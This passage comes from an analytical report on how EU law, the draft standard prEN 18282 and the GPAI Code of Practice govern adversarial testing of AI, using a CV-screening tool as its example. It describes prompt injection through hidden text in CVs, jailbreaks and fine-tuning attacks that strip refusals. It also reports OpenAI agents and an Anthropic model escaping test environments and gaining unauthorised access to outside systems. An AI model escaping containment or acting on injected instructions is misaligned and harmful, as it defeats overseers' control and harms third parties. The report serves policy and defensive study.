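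That is realistic, but it gives providers a lot of discretion. The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. An applicant who cheats their way onto a shortlist displaces an honest one, which could be a matter of fair access to work. A provider might instead describe the cheating as a commercial nuisance for the employer and rate the residual risk as low.

The reference to the state of the art can raise or lower the duty. If a much better defence against prompt injection became standard, providers would have to match it without any change to the law. At present the reference probably lowers the duty. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they attacked, so a provider that used one of them could plausibly claim to have done what the field knows how to do.

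The phrase creates a similar problem for tests. Tamponi and colleagues take state-of-the-art practice to mean what is widely accepted as good practice at a given time. Tests with a fixed set of attacks are still so common that a provider could call them the accepted method. An authority could answer that specialists have known since at least 2018 that such tests can be badly misleading. The authority would have the better scientific argument, but the words "generally acknowledged" would give the provider's position some support.

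Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they choose themselves, before seeing the results. If they trade one requirement against another, they must record the decision in the technical documentation. A provider that used the best combination of defences in Mu and colleagues' experiments, which rejected many honest candidates, would need to record that trade-off. But the documentation is meant for authorities and notified bodies, so the employer who buys the software might never see it.

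### Why the wording is so general

There are good reasons to keep figures out of the Act. It covers toys, medical devices, credit scoring and border control, and the two studies of medical images show that even closely related applications can need different tests.

Numerical thresholds would also become outdated. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, research on attacks was still largely about image classifiers, so lawmakers would probably have set any threshold for images. A general duty covers prompt injection without amendment. A fixed threshold can also lead providers to stop improving once they meet it, whereas a duty tied to the state of the art can become more demanding over time.

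These are good reasons to leave the number of attack attempts and the highest permissible success rate to other documents. They don't explain why Article 15 has no duty to state the threat model and attack budget behind a claim of resistance. Such a duty would work for a toy as well as for a credit scoring system, and it wouldn't become outdated. Lawmakers were willing to prescribe a method elsewhere in the Act, where they explicitly require adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models.

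### Who checks compliance

The provider of recruitment software checks it for compliance, as is typical for systems listed in Annex III. Article 43 can require a notified body in only one of the list's eight areas, biometrics.

AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. If a notified body has to approve a medical device, for example, it must also check that the device's AI complies with Article 15. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The Act keeps this option for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers can't meet that condition through standards alone until the cybersecurity standard is final and cited in the Official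 Journal. After that, fewer products may face an outside check.

Notified bodies that already work under a product law will do some of the first outside checks. They may assess AI in products covered by that law before they are designated under the AI Act, if they meet certain of the Act's conditions, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Machinery is an exception to this arrangement. The Omnibus changed the rules so that Article 15 no longer applies to it directly, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

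Providers can also meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through other laws. A certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act counts as far as it covers the same requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, and a system that meets those rules counts as compliant with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Both routes avoid duplicate work, but they could let a provider rely on a check designed for ordinary software unless the people applying them make sure that it includes attacks on the model.

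### Dates and missing guidance

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standardisation organisations missed their first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

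The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, deal with which systems are high-risk. Guidelines on Article 15 seem not to have appeared yet. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps between the Act and product law, but none for the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15.

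Some products will stay outside the Act even after the new dates. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Systems for private employers have no such deadline, so a CV reader first sold in November 2027 could be sold indefinitely without meeting Article 15, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

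## The draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

If the detail that Article 15 leaves out is anywhere, the maker of the CV reader will find it in the EU's cybersecurity standard for AI. The standard is still a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually called prEN 18282. It is meant to support Article 15(5), which deals with attacks. If the Commission cites the final version in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will gain the presumption of conformity.

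### Who writes it and when it could take effect

Working group 5 of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote the draft. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the secretariat. The standards bodies of 34 countries, including Britain and Switzerland, can comment on the draft and must adopt the final text unchanged as a national standard.

The group is working to a request that the European Commission renewed in June 2025. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for enough technical detail to ensure compliance and, where applicable, for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The deadline was 31 August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC did not send the draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, until 7 May 2026.

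In Germany the enquiry ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the draft from the national standards body, DIN. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry lists no result and gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, with citation to follow later. The Commission cited the quality-management standard, EN 18286, about a year after its enquiry began in autumn 2025. At that pace, it would cite the cybersecurity standard in spring 2027, roughly half a year before Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment software.

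That timetable could slip, but the amended Act sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules to start. If the standard is late, providers will have to show that they meet Article 15 without it. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting these rules only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), a trade union publication, reported.

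To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry. If they do, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The standard could therefore be published, and perhaps cited, with a serious gap in its testing clause that a commenter had already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The shortcut may not be needed for prEN 18282. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN-CENELEC.

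The Commission makes the final decision on whether to cite a standard, and must first assess whether the text fulfils its request and satisfies the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. It can choose to cite only parts of a standard, so in principle it could accept most of prEN 18282 and withhold the presumption of conformity where the text is too weak. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that Commission officials are involved in JTC 21, so the drafters should hear about serious objections before that decision.

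### From circumstances to measures

Clauses 5 to 10 lead the provider from a description of the system to a set of protective measures. For the CV reader, the steps might look like this:

1. Circumstances (clause 6): the provider describes how the software runs and which assets need protection. Anyone can upload a CV, and a high rating is worth cheating for.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7): the model can't reliably tell a candidate's text from an instruction.
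3. Threats (clause 8): applicants hide instructions or keywords in their CVs.
4. Risks (clause 9): the provider judges which risks are relevant and which it can accept.
5. Measures (clause 10): the provider chooses and installs protection.

Clause 10 has a section for each of the five types of attack in Article 15, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack. "Control" means limiting the consequences, for instance by having a recruiter read every CV that the software would reject or promote on weak evidence. The provider then tests the system under clause 11 and documents everything under clause 12.

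A mistake in the fourth step could carry through to the end, because a provider that dismisses hidden text as a minor risk has little reason to test for it. The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk makes this mistake easier. The definition, adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, combines the size of a loss or disruption with its probability. One of the notes refers to harm to "an organization", a term that doesn't cover an honest applicant who loses a place on the shortlist. The introduction does mention harm to fundamental rights, but a provider could still follow the definition and count only the employer's losses.

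Probability is also hard to estimate when the attacker adapts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 1% of real CVs contained hidden text. That share reflects the tricks applicants knew, and it could rise quickly if somebody published a template that worked.

The draft standard covers organisational as well as technical measures against attack, and is clearer than the Act on this point. However, its annex on organisational controls is "informative", which in a standard means that it contains advice and no requirements.

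The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. An early version of the Commission's request also asked for protection against attacks on the underlying IT infrastructure, according to the original project proposal in *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI. The narrower scope avoids duplicating existing standards, but an attacker can combine the two kinds of weakness. They therefore need to be tested together, and covering them in separate standards makes that combined testing easier to miss.

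### Small perturbations and prompt injection

prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example as an input that differs from a typical one by a "small perturbation" and causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is artificial noise in an image. This definition comes from research on image classifiers and fits language models badly, since an attacker can add a whole page of text to a CV as easily as one word.

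The draft defines prompt injection as "direct" if the attacker gives instructions straight to the system and "indirect" if the attacker plants them in data, such as a document, that the system processes later. The hidden line in a CV is therefore an indirect prompt injection. The definition of direct prompt injection is broad enough to include jailbreaks.

Hidden keywords are the most common trick in real CVs. They contain no instructions, and a long block of them is hardly a small perturbation. They do fit a third term, "model evasion", which the draft defines as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. The term also appears in the title of the section on measures against adversarial attacks. A careful provider would therefore include hidden keywords in its tests, but a less careful one could test a few small changes of wording and report that it had tested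 adversarial examples as defined.

The contents list also suggests that the draft gives less space to language models than to older problems. The section on threats related to generative AI, including large language models, comes at the end of clause 10 and takes up a page at most. It has none of the five headings, from "prevent" to "control", that the other sections have. Clause 10 may also cover prompt injection elsewhere, but none of the headings in the testing clause mentions it.

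### What is public about the testing clause

Clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements", is the part most relevant to adaptive attackers, but the public can't read it for free. The free sample ends in the definitions, and national standards bodies sell the full draft, from €149.80 in Germany. The Court of Justice recognised in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. That judgment should help people who want to read the final text, but it did not concern drafts out for comment.

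The drafters seem to have said little in public about the clause. A representative of the working group was due to present the draft at a webinar on 28 May 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar*, but the programme contains only a general outline.

The headings are public, though, and they can be compared with what a testable requirement has to state:

| Element | Closest heading in clause 11 | What the heading leaves open |
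|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 11.5.2 Identification of relevant adversarial attacks; 11.5.4 Attacker knowledge assumptions | Whether the attacker must know the defences |
| Attack budget | 11.5.3 Test design and execution | Whether the provider must meet, or even report, any amount of effort |
| Tester | 11.8 Composite and red-team testing | Whether the provider's own staff may play the attacker |
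| Acceptance criterion | 11.9 Acceptance criteria | Whether the standard or the provider sets the pass mark |
| Period of validity | 11.2 Life cycle triggers | Which events require a new test |

The heading on attacker knowledge is a good sign, because developers who replay a fixed set of attacks rarely say what they assume the attacker knows. That assumption can completely change the result, as it did when Zhan and colleagues attacked a filter designed to block gibberish. If section 11.5.4 lets the provider assume an ignorant attacker, the provider can report the lower attack success rate and still comply.

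Attackers need the chance to try attacks on the target as well as knowledge, and that chance can matter more. Clause 11 has no heading for access or the number of attempts. The drafters may cover both under test design, but the contents list doesn't show it.

Section 11.8 pairs red-team testing, in which people play the attacker and choose their own methods, with "composite" testing, which presumably means testing combinations of attacks or components. If so, it would address the weakness of testing a filter and a model separately. In a European standard, "shall" expresses a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so if the section uses "should", a provider could skip the only test in which a human attacker is free to adapt.

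The triggers in section 11.2 could be useful if they include changes of configuration, which the drafters define to include system prompts and execution settings. Reducing how long a model reasons would be such a change, and experiments by Mu and colleagues suggest that it can make attacks far more successful. A newly published attack is a harder case because it changes nothing in the product, so it isn't obviously an event in the product's life cycle. The draft discusses how threats evolve, but only in another informative annex, which can't oblige anyone to test again.

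Clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 39. Its acceptance criteria share a page with the red-team section and the beginning of clause 12, and DIN's contents list shows that they also do so in the German edition. The criteria for every kind of high-risk system, from toys to border control, therefore take up less than a page. The drafters can't have moved the detail to another document, because the draft has no normative references, meaning that it doesn't make any other standard part of its requirements. Less than a page is enough for a rule that the provider must set its own pass mark before testing, but almost certainly too little for pass marks and attack budgets for different types of product.

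Clause 12 might partly make up for this. It has sections on documenting tests and on the instructions for use, which the employer receives. If the drafters require the provider to state the attack success rate and attack budget in those instructions, a buyer could at least compare products.

### Objective criteria and the provider's discretion

According to its scope clause, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The drafters used the same wording in their original project proposal.

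The introduction also contains four principles for interpreting the standard, two of which bear on this promise. Under Principle 4, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Criteria can still be objective without such a guarantee. For example, a rule that at most two of 200 unsuitable candidates may reach the shortlist after 500 attempts each is objective, even though it does not guarantee that a 501st attempt would fail.

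Principle 3 is more of a problem. Where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences that work for one type of AI may not exist for another, and a rigid list would force some providers to install useless protection. But the provider initially decides what is reasonably attainable and whether its alternative is good enough. For recruitment software, no notified body checks that judgement before the product goes on sale.

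It is also unclear whether Principle 3 extends to tests. The drafters define a measure as an action to address risks or to "ensure compliance with applicable requirements", which could include a test. A small company might then argue that an adaptive attack is beyond its means and replay a public collection of attacks instead. An authority could reply that measures belong to clause 10 and tests to clause 11, so the exception does not cover tests. The authority's reading would much better protect the promise of objective criteria, and the drafters could settle the question by adding one sentence.

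A third possibility is to keep the exception and make it testable. The provider could use any alternative that withstood the same attack with the same budget. It would then justify its choice with a result that an assessor can check, not just an argument.

Principle 4 also ties protection to the state of the art. The Commission's request defines this as a stage of technical capability that is based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice. This definition strengthens an authority's case against tests with fixed attacks, because researchers have shown many times that such tests can mislead, enough for the finding to count as consolidated. The reference to accepted good practice still gives the provider some support.

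### The argument about fixed numbers

The drafters' introduction gives the main argument against fixed numbers. The effect of a protective measure depends on how the provider implements it, the data, the model's architecture, and the system's scale and operating environment. A limit of 500 attempts might be generous for a medical device that only hospital staff can reach and far too low for a website open to millions. The techniques are also changing, so any number would become outdated.

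Tamponi and colleagues agree that one number can't suit every system, but they object that planned standards are kept general to accommodate this variety. Their criticism of the robustness standards applies equally to a testing clause of about three pages. A provider given neither a number nor a list of options has to invent its own test, and it has an obvious interest in inventing one its product will pass.

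The Commission's wording supports both sides. Its request describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", which would normally mean they specify a result and leave the method open, but elsewhere it accepts specifications based on a process or methodology. A standard that tells providers to identify threats, choose measures and run tests is based on a process. A provider can follow it faithfully and still sell software that fails against most attacks.

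The critics have the better case on whether providers should have to report the attack budget they used in testing. The drafters' reasons count against setting a single budget for all products, but not against requiring this disclosure, which would add very little to the cost of a test that the provider has to run anyway.

### Robustness standards and other guidance

The standard on accidental failures is further behind. JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in part 2 of the series prEN 18229, for which working group 4 is responsible, but the text has since been split into two projects. Robustness is now part 5, which began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and accuracy is part 4, for which DIN's page lists the same starting date. Neither page lists a draft for comment. Part 2 now covers transparency, although DIN's project page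 still has the old title above a description of the new content.

Providers may therefore have a standard for attacks well before they have one for errors. This complicates testing for a system that reads CVs. The system responds the same way to an honest sentence of self-promotion and to one copied as a trick, but two working groups are writing the tests for these cases on different timetables.

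ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has already finished its own standard, EN 304 223, which it announced on 14 January (ETSI, 2026). It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life cycle. The Commission addressed its request only to CEN and CENELEC and told them to take ETSI's work into account "as appropriate". Following EN 304 223 may help a provider prepare, but doesn't by itself give the provider the presumption of conformity.

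An earlier report from ETSI describes methods for testing the security of AI. In metamorphic testing, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as reordering a candidate's hobbies, and checks whether the output changes. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems and looks for disagreement. A separate section covers attacks that require full knowledge of the system. So when prEN 18282 was drafted, there was already a model for sorting tests by what the attacker knows.

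The international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, which is the natural place for their work on red teaming. It was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. ISO and IEC have already published a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. The Commission allows European drafters to base a harmonised standard on an international one only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. Even a good international method for red teaming would therefore need checking, and probably rewriting, before it could support Article 15.

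Until the harmonised European standards are ready, some providers can use national guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide with practical recommendations on robustness, which it planned to update after the EU had amended the Act. The guide refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, a number now assigned to transparency. A Spanish company can use the guide to start work early, but it will have to recheck that work once parts 4 and 5 and the cybersecurity standard are final.

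## Article 55 and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The maker of the CV reader has until December 2027 to comply with Article 15, but the company that supplies its language model may already have a legal duty to attack that model. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document "adversarial testing". A risk is systemic if it stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security.

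Article 55 requires adversarial testing, whereas Article 15 requires only that systems resist attack. Article 55 doesn't set an attack budget or a pass mark, only that the protocols and tools must reflect the state of the art. It also doesn't specify who should carry out the attacks. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows "internal or independent external testing" and calls for providers to evaluate a model, particularly before its first release.

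The two articles also deal with different dangers. Article 55 is meant to stop a model from contributing to large-scale harm, so the typical attack is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection. A model can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still follow an instruction hidden in a CV. The maker of the CV reader therefore can't use its supplier's Article 55 tests as evidence that its own product is secure.

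### The status of the Code

Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the current Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security concerns models with systemic risk.

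Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still find that a signatory had tested too little.

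Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, and they may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

### How hard to attack the safeguards

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further, for instance to remove its refusals. The provider must also consider how it releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters and retrain it. The Code doesn't specify an attack success rate below which a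 safeguard counts as sufficiently robust.

Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the safeguards under attack. A safeguard's test must be broader and deeper the more the provider relies on that safeguard to judge a risk acceptable. This is sensible because a weak filter does little harm if the model lacks the information to help with a weapon, but a quick check isn't enough if the filter is all that keeps a capable model from helping. Testers must also consider whether anyone has already got around the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective.

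Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques", and the Code defines this phrase more strictly than the Commission's request for harmonised standards does. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so a signatory could hardly justify replaying last year's jailbreaks. This definition is probably the Code's best protection against weak tests, although the AI Office would have to argue its meaning case by case.

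Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example through better prompts, extra tools or further training. It requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the provider's risk scenario. The rule seems aimed mainly at testing the model's capabilities, but it applies to all the required evaluations, including tests of safeguards.

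The principle is sound because it derives the attack budget from the threat model, but the provider writes the scenario. A company that assumes a lone amateur attacker can test with an amateur's skills, while one that assumes a well-funded group with a trained chemist has to do much more. Both can claim to follow the Code unless the AI Office objects to the scenario.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Members might show this through a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work. Where appropriate, teams get access to the model's internal calculations, its reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They can compare that version with the released one to separate the model's capabilities from the effect of its safeguards.

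Teams also need enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is the closest figure in the Code to an attack budget for jailbreaks, but it is only indicative. The 20 days also include designing, debugging and analysing the evaluation, so the attack itself may take only a few days. Days are a poor measure of effort too, because a tester could spend 20 days using either a weak attacking model with few queries or a strong one with many.

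The Code is better on disclosure. Before release, the provider must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office that describes how it conducted and scored the evaluations and what access and other resources the testers had. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These requirements come close to a duty to report the attack budget, which Article 15 does not impose.

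The provider sets its own acceptance criterion, usually as a series of risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. It must add a safety margin in case attackers get around the safeguards, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

### The attacker with €1 million

The Code is much more specific about theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Providers must state which attackers their security is designed to stop, and these must include "non-state external threats". The glossary describes such a threat as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These professionals already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

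The Code has no comparable description of the attacker for jailbreaks, so a provider can't tell whether its safeguards should withstand one person working for an afternoon or ten people working for several months.

One possible reason is that network security is an older field with established ways of describing attackers. For protecting weights, the Code refers providers to a report by the research organisation RAND. Another possible reason is that misusers differ, since making a weapon and running a manipulation campaign take different skills. But thieves also differ, and the drafters still chose one reference attacker as a minimum. They could have done the same for each of the four risks.

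The €1 million figure describes an attacker, and providers do not have to hire ten professionals for several months to break into their own networks. The Code calls for red-teaming that is frequent enough for the risk, and for outside security reviews if the provider's own expertise is inadequate. The description still gives a reviewer something definite to compare the provider's defences with, while testers of safeguards have no similar description to use.

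### Independent evaluators

The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider or its affiliates. The evaluator must also be free to reach its own conclusions, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. It isn't clear when a fee becomes financial dependence. A small testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI developer would presumably fail the definition, but a firm with ten developers as clients might pass.

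The AI Office is trying to make this more precise. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The AI Office may still change its views.

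The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets a more concrete rule for experts the Commission appoints for its own model evaluations. The Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider contracts with the provider concerned, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The Code has no equivalent period for evaluators chosen by providers.

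Recital 114 treats internal and external testing as alternatives, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires both. Outside evaluators should get adequate access, time and resources, whatever happens in practice. The provider can do without them in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which may be one that the provider released before the Code appeared or one that has been through the full risk assessment.
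- The provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

To count as similarly safe, a model must not create a materially different risk scenario or score meaningfully higher on simple benchmarks. It must also have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would foreseeably increase the risk. This exception makes sense for a smaller version of an existing model. But benchmark scores measure ability rather than resistance to attack, and a weakness in a safeguard may remain unknown until somebody attacks it. A model could therefore qualify for the exception despite a weakness that an outside evaluator might have found.

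The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse because the Code doesn't say what the provider has to pay. A provider could offer unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications and go ahead with its own tests.

Measure 3.5 requires outside testing to continue after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, that version's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must not retaliate against them by legal or technical means. Evaluators need this protection because testing a safeguard looks much like trying to misuse the model, and a provider could otherwise close their accounts or sue them.

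Evaluators lose the protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully use confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, and longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Because providers select these evaluators from applicants, a researcher who finds a jailbreak without having applied may not be protected.

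### When the provider must test again

The Code has several re-testing triggers, which lead to different amounts of work:

| Trigger | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A point the provider has set in advance, such as a stage of development or an amount of training compute (Measure 1.2) | Lighter tests, which may be automated | When the model reaches that point |
| First release (Measure 1.2) | Full risk assessment and Model Report | Before release |
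| A deliberate change that undermines the provider's case for the model's safety (Measure 7.6) | Full assessment and updated report | Before the changed model is released |
| Another event that undermines the case, such as a serious incident or a better test method (Measure 7.6) | Full assessment and updated report | Within a "reasonable" time after the provider learns of it |
| Six months since the last report, for the provider's most capable models (Measure 7.6) | Full assessment and updated report | Every six months, with exceptions |
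| Twelve months since release, or earlier doubts about the provider's risk framework (Measure 1.3) | Review of the framework and of whether the company has followed it | Every 12 months, or sooner if doubts arise |

The provider must send an updated Model Report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers that the provider is acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

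Measure 7.6 covers a case that Article 15 leaves open, where the model stays the same but attackers improve. Its examples include developments that materially improve the methods for evaluating models. A jailbreaking program that was as large an advance as Kurakin and colleagues' swarm was for prompt injection would probably count. Incidents and near misses involving a similar model also count, so a provider is supposed to learn from its competitors' failures.

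The regular six-month update is a weaker safeguard. A provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed, even if attacks have improved a great deal. The provider then has to re-test only if it notices the improvement and accepts that this undermines its earlier case, with no fixed deadline. A full assessment may also reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so an updated report may not include tests with new attacks.

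The Code's examples of relevant changes include an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer. More computing power can make a model more capable, but Mu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when a model reasoned less. A reduction could also count as a relevant change, because the list isn't exhaustive, but a provider that watches only for growing capabilities could easily miss it.

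### Signatories and published reports

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but still has to comply with the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's (2025) *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

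The public sees much less of the testing than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish a summary of a Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and signatories may remove sensitive details. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help people misuse the model. But a company could follow the Code without publishing an attack success rate, an attack budget or a threat model. A published summary is therefore weak evidence of whether the company tested its safeguards as hard as the Code requires, and outsiders depend on the AI Office to check.

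### The Commission's powers

For the first year, providers had these duties but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The power to evaluate matters most for adaptive attacks, because the Commission can try an attack itself instead of relying on the provider's account. The implementing act lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and inspect and change the model's state while testing it. The Commission can set minimum speeds and processing capacity, so a provider can't answer slowly to frustrate an attack that needs many attempts. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the Commission's activity.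 Otherwise, the provider could watch the attack develop and block it before the test ended.

The Commission may not have the staff to use these powers often. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, including members of its scientific panel.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has provisionally found an infringement and sees a risk of serious harm. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can lodge complaints that lead to proceedings. The maker of the CV reader could complain about its supplier, though hidden text in CVs is probably not a systemic risk.

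The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named external evaluation as a subject of such requests.

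### OpenAI, Anthropic and testing before release

The first major test of these powers concerns accidents during testing. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

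Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree with the Commission's apparent view that the Act covers such accidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. They argue that a model still in testing is therefore not legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

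The Act's wording partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", and Recital 114 expects evaluation before release. The Code's signatories, who include both companies, recognise that they should manage risks during development. However, the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as beginning when a provider releases a model but also covering the work that led up to the release. A provider would then break the law by releasing a model without first testing it properly, but not if its model caused damage in a test and never reached the market. The exclusion also wouldn't protect a company testing a model already on the market. The lawyers' argument is therefore strongest for models that never reach the market, and the outcome may depend on which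 models were involved.

Whether the exclusion applies will affect how safely companies run demanding tests. The Code directs them to draw out a model's full abilities, if necessary by using a version with few safeguards, which can do more damage if it escapes. If the exclusion applies, the Commission could penalise a company for testing too little before release, but might have no power to act when a thorough test of an unreleased model harms someone else.

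## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute has to ask a company to open a model for testing, whereas the European Commission can order it to. But the institute began testing leading models in November 2023, almost three years before the Commission got its powers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and until then had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

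### Testing by agreement

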